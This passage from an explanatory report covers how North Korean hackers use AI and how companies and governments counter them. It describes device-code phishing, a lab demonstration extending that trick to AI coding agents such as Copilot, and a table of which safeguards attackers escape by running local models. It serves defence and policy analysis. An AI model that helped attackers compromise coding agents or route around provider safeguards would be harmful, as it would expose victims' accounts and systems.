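Against North Korean attacks, the block is mostly a precaution. IntelFusions names no North Korean group that has used device codes. The best-known state campaign began in August 2024 and targeted governments, defence companies and others on four continents. Microsoft (2025) judged with moderate confidence that the hackers were aligned with Russia. But the method is now easy to obtain. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) describes a criminal service that offered it to customers along with AI-assisted lures. Microsoft and its partners disrupted the service after it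 had targeted thousands of accounts (Sandle, 2026).

Oren and Edry (2026), in *The risks of device code authentication for AI coding agents*, showed in a laboratory that the device code trick can extend to coding agents, using GitHub's Copilot as the example. A company that blocks device codes for its Microsoft accounts may still be exposed through other services with their own sign-in systems.

The rest of Microsoft's October advice is more routine. It recommends Safe Links and Safe Attachments, which check links and attached files for malicious content, and putting internet-facing systems behind a VPN or a web application firewall, which filters out malicious requests. Shielding those systems matters more now that two North Korean groups use ARTEX, because an attack agent can only probe systems it can reach.

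### What AI companies can do

AI companies can refuse requests and close accounts. They can also warn one another, as Cursor did about HexagonalRodent. But nobody knows how much these measures reduce the number of attacks. cyberwarrior76 points out that companies publish how many accounts they ban but not what the hackers did next, and doubts that anyone can measure the effect.

Local models defeat some of these measures and leave others untouched.

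| Measure | Does running a local model defeat it? |
|---|---|
| AI provider refuses a request or closes an account | Yes |
| AI provider spots stolen material and warns the victim | Yes |
| Developer removes hacking data before releasing an open-weight model | Partly, because attackers can choose another model |
| Email or code-hosting company closes an account | No |
| Employer monitors computers and checks applicants | No |
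| Government prosecutes helpers | No |

Unlike account bans, safeguards in open-weight models stay with the model after someone downloads it. But as Kimi K3.1 Pro showed, they may remove only a small part of the model's hacking ability, and they do little against phishing. Limits on the sale of advanced chips have a similar gap, because small models don't need them.

Email and code-hosting companies may therefore have more influence than AI companies over hackers who use local models. The hackers still need accounts to send messages and deliver malware. Microsoft suspended 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts that North Korean workers had created. The GitHub access token in the youth-camp attack no longer works, so that copy of the malware can't use it to collect new instructions.

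Such disruption may not last long. Within days of the August report, the attackers were using new shortcuts and still relying on GitHub. They may have lost some time and some infected computers, but they clearly had other accounts ready.

### What governments can do

North Korea's hackers mostly live where Western police can't arrest them, so governments have concentrated on the people who help them. This makes sense against the fake-worker scheme, because AI can write a résumé but can't receive a laptop or open a bank account in person. cyberwarrior76 argues that the scheme now depends more on the supply of stolen identities and willing helpers than on the workers' abilities.

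An American indictment in January 2025 shows how a few helpers can support fake remote workers at many companies. It named two North Koreans and three helpers, and described fake remote work at at least 64 American companies between 2018 and 2024. Ten of those companies paid at least $866,255, an average of about $87,000 each. If the other 54 had paid the same average, the total would have been around $5.5 million. ITPro also reports that two Americans were sentenced over laptop farms that let workers pass as US-based employees.

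Closing a laptop farm can end several jobs at once, whatever AI the workers use. But the workers can recruit new helpers, and Microsoft found some advertising for them under the pretence of a partnership that would help a candidate get an IT job. Prosecutions are also slow, and cyberwarrior76 estimates that they usually become public one to three years after the crimes.

Sanctions target North Korea's money by making it illegal for companies to deal with the people named and by giving banks and cryptocurrency exchanges a reason to freeze funds. The clearest evidence that targeting the money can deprive North Korea of a large sum comes from the Binance theft. Companies froze about $2.85 billion afterwards by tracing and intercepting the stolen funds, though sanctions may have had little to do with it.

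There is no comparable evidence that prosecutions or sanctions have reduced the number of fake workers. The sevenfold rise in North Korean job applications that Pindrop reported came after several rounds of both. The rise might have been steeper without them, but it suggests that employers can't rely on these measures alone.

Governments can also warn likely victims, which takes few resources and doesn't depend on catching anyone. The FBI's QR-code alert to think tanks described the pretexts that Kimsuky had used. A researcher who has read it may hesitate over an unexpected questionnaire, however well AI has written the invitation.
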